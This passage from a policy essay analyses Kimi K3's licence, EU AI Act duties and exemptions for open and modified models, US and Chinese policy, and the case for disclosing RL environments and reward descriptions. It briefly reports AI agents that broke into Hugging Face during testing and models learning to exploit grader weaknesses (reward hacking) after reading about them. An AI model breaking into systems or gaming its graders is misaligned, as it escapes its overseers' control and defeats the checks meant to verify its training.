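| Credit | Keep the notice | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Keep the notice; large products must display "Kimi K3" |
| Express patent licence | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to publish training materials | None | None | None |

Most people may therefore fine-tune K3, keep the new weights private and sell the result. The licence covers "inference and training code" as well as weights, but it only grants rights to code Moonshot publishes and does not require Moonshot to publish any.

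The main restriction applies to "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to a language model, for inference or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that does this needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million from all sources over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The definition also covers services that fine-tune K3 for customers, so the easiest way to retrain the model may depend on Moonshot's consent.

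The definition excludes finished products that use the model only inside particular features or a harness, so a coding agent built on K3 would normally be exempt. But if a company or its affiliate runs any model service and passes the revenue limit, the company needs the agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose". Read literally, this requirement would apply to Cursor, because its owner, SpaceX, also sells access to its Grok models.

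Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use or to use through Moonshot or its certified partners. These terms are stricter than those of Kimi K2, whose licence added only a similar display rule to the MIT text. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* classes the K2 licence as permissive. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source", a choice Willison (2026) approves of.

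Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of the separate agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would be $4.50. When the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at about Moonshot's prices. Revenue sharing may partly explain why the hosts had not undercut Moonshot, though they had also had very little time to do so.

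K3's licence has no clause on distillation, so someone who downloads the model may train a smaller one on its rollouts. Customers who use Kimi models through a host may have fewer rights. For example, Databricks, a data and AI platform, forbids customers from using Kimi models or their outputs to train or distil a competing model, though its terms do not name K3.

### The European exemption for open-source models

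The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and first makes it available in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

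An open-source model is exempt from some of the duties if it meets three conditions:

- The licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require credit, or require modified versions to carry the same terms, and may include proportionate safety restrictions.
- The provider does not charge for any of this, whether in money or in personal data. It may sell optional support.
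- The weights are public, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model.

The third condition requires much less disclosure than the Open Source AI Definition, which also requires training code and a detailed description of the data. A developer can qualify in Europe without publishing any training tasks.

The exemption frees the provider from preparing technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if it is based elsewhere. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission keeps these two duties because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into a model or whether the developer respected copyright. The Commission published a template for the summary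 in July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

K3 almost certainly does not qualify. The guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for specific uses, and they count charging for use above a certain scale as payment for the model.

K3 would probably lose the exemption even under a plain MIT licence, because the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used to train K3, but it used 15.5 trillion for the much smaller K2.

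The exemption exists because open models help research and the economy, and because publishing the weights already makes a model fairly transparent. It doesn't cover very capable models, because neither reason shows that they are safe. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties don't suit open-weight models well. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the order would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

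### Do any duties reach environments, verifiers or RL code?

The European Commission's guidelines do not mention environments, verifiers or reinforcement learning code when describing these duties. The public summary covers training content, which could include task descriptions and the code repositories that tasks start from. "Content" seems unlikely to cover a program that scores attempts, and a summary would also be too brief to rebuild a task from.

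The technical documentation goes further, covering the training process as well as the data, architecture and computing resources, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act also lists what the model is designed to optimise for among the required contents, which is hard to explain for an agent trained with RL without describing the rewards. But a description is enough, and the provider gives the documentation to the AI Office only on request. Companies that build on the model receive a separate document about its data, technical requirements and intended tasks, which need not explain how the developer graded the agent.

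The open-source exemption therefore removes the duty most likely to make developers describe the rewards used in training. A developer that trains an agent with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and releases it under the MIT licence does not have to write that description, even for the regulator.

The AI Office can also demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Act allows it to request source code for the evaluation. Such a request could cover RL code and verifiers, but what the office obtains remains confidential.

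These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received one, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it could inspect few RL environments closely.

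The main change since the guidelines appeared is that enforcement has begun. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed other parts of the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page now shows a consolidated text. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold for systemic risk, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and governments wanted.

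虎嗅网 points to a possible gap in the EU AI Act. The Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before release, which could cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during testing. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap. They count a model's life from the start of its main pretraining run, so a provider's duties can include RL. They also treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service. An experimental model that is neither released nor used internally in this way could still fall outside the Act.

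### Is Cursor the provider of Composer 2?

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission asks whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Cursor says about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5. By that estimate, the modification used about three times as much compute as the base model, which is about nine times the threshold.

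The figure is uncertain because Cursor has not said what it counted. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". They do not specify whether generating RL rollouts qualifies. In Xiaomi's run, updating the weights accounted for 43.5% of the cost. If the same share applied to all of Cursor's compute and nothing else counted, the modification would use 3 × 0.435 = 1.3 times the original model's compute, well over the threshold of a third. Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of Cursor's compute counted. That is unlikely because Cursor did a lot of continued pretraining, which clearly counts.

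By this test, Cursor became the provider of a general-purpose model when it offered Composer 2 in the EU. It could argue that a model specialised in coding is not general-purpose, or that the change was less significant than the compute suggests. If both arguments failed, it would have to document its changes, have a copyright policy for the data it added, publish a summary of that data and appoint a European representative. It could not use the open-source exemption because it has not released the weights.

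Composer 2 might also count as a model with systemic risk. Pretraining K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Moonshot trained K2.5 further. If K2.5 accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, as Cursor's figure implies, the total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit of 10²⁵. This calculation uses a broader definition of compute that includes the original training and the generation of private synthetic data, so rollouts probably count. A modest error in Cursor's figure could put the total below the limit.

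When the European Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold, and that still seems right for most outsiders. Xiaomi's RL run used well under 1% as many tokens as its pretraining, and a LoRA adapter usually takes far less computing than such a run. But a company can start from an open model and do most of the training itself, as Composer 2 shows.

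The rules also don't require developers to count compute spent on "parent" models used for distillation towards the threshold for systemic risk. Moonshot distilled K3 from nine models that it had trained with RL, so K3's total might exclude much of the compute spent on that RL.

### American and Chinese policy

The US and Chinese governments have both officially encouraged open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House left developers to decide whether to release their models and said the federal government should create a supportive environment for open ones. In August 2025, China's State Council called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its plan to spread AI through the economy. President Xi repeated the commitment to open source in July 2026, the same week Moonshot announced K3.

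American policy has been less settled in practice, mainly because the strongest open models are Chinese. Officials considered restricting access to Chinese laboratories, issuing an official warning about them, and adopting supply-chain security rules against Chinese open models, according to an Axios report quoted in Lambert's essay *Kimi K3*. The White House also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Such an order could discourage the hosts that most K3 users depend on, but it would not stop anyone from running a downloaded copy.

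In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's closed Fable 5, and the model briefly went offline worldwide. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), another Chinese commentary, says this made European companies more interested in Chinese open weights, which a foreign government cannot switch off. It also warns that China might restrict exports of frontier weights. That would be hard to reconcile with Xi's commitment. Lambert infers from the release of K3 that the Chinese government does not see serious risks in current models, but it could change its mind as they improve.

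These measures concern who may release, host or export weights, and would not make developers publish more about training. Some American state laws come closer. 虎嗅网 reports that California's SB 53 counts later retraining towards its compute threshold and that a new Illinois law applies to the development of models as well as their deployment. But the main duty to disclose under these laws still arises at deployment, and the commentary suggests that controls on training itself are more likely to come through internal risk assessments and yearly outside audits.

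### Should developers have to disclose more?

Publishing environments with their verifiers would help fine-tuning the most. It would also reduce concentration a little by sparing small companies the cost of building tasks, though they would still need chips. But a strict duty to publish everything would force developers to break contracts with vendors or rebuild their collections, and would make public the tasks that train agents to attack computer systems. If the duty applied only to companies that release weights, they could avoid it by keeping the weights private, and outsiders would have less than they do now.

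Developers could reduce these drawbacks by waiting to publish tasks until their own agents solve nearly all of them, when the tasks have little value left for training the next model. Like Xiaomi's release, these old tasks would help people who train small models more than someone retraining K3.

Governments could reward publication instead of requiring it. The EU's exemption gives a developer that publishes only weights the same relief as one that also publishes its data, code and tasks. The EU could reserve part of that relief for fuller releases. But the exemption is not available above 10²⁵ training operations, so this change would not influence the developers of the strongest agents. Governments could also fund computing on condition that the resulting tasks are open. This would probably attract more of these developers, and would help academic groups that cannot afford large runs.

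Reward descriptions would mainly help auditors. If a developer published a page on what it rewarded, what it penalised and which bad behaviours appeared in training, auditors would know where to look for problems. Cursor's account of Composer 2 includes some of this information. Outsiders who fine-tune a model would also know which behaviours might return. The descriptions take little effort to produce, and large developers may have to prepare much of this information for the AI Office anyway.

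A public description of a grader's weaknesses could enter the next model's pretraining data and help that model exploit them, much as the invented documents did in the 2025 auditing game. Developers should therefore publish what their rewards are meant to encourage but keep unfixed flaws private.

RL logs that contain only curves of scores, crashes and detected hacks, like those Xiaomi published, reveal little. Full rollouts would be more useful for both auditing and fine-tuning, but a developer's rivals could use them for distillation. The rollouts may also contain private data and working attacks, and checking 100 billion tokens for these would be a large job.

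Giving rollouts, graders and dangerous tasks only to auditors avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's embedded assessors already receive some of this material, and a law could require similar access at every developer whose models exceed a given level of capability, whether or not it releases weights. This would not help outsiders fine-tune models or reduce concentration. It would also require many more skilled auditors than the AI Office has, and the public would still depend on what the auditors were allowed to report.

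The case for a legal duty to disclose is strongest for reward descriptions, which are useful to auditors and place little burden on developers. Rollouts and current graders are better suited to confidential access. For environments, public funding and delayed release look more promising than a legal duty, because a developer that finds the duty too expensive can stop releasing weights.
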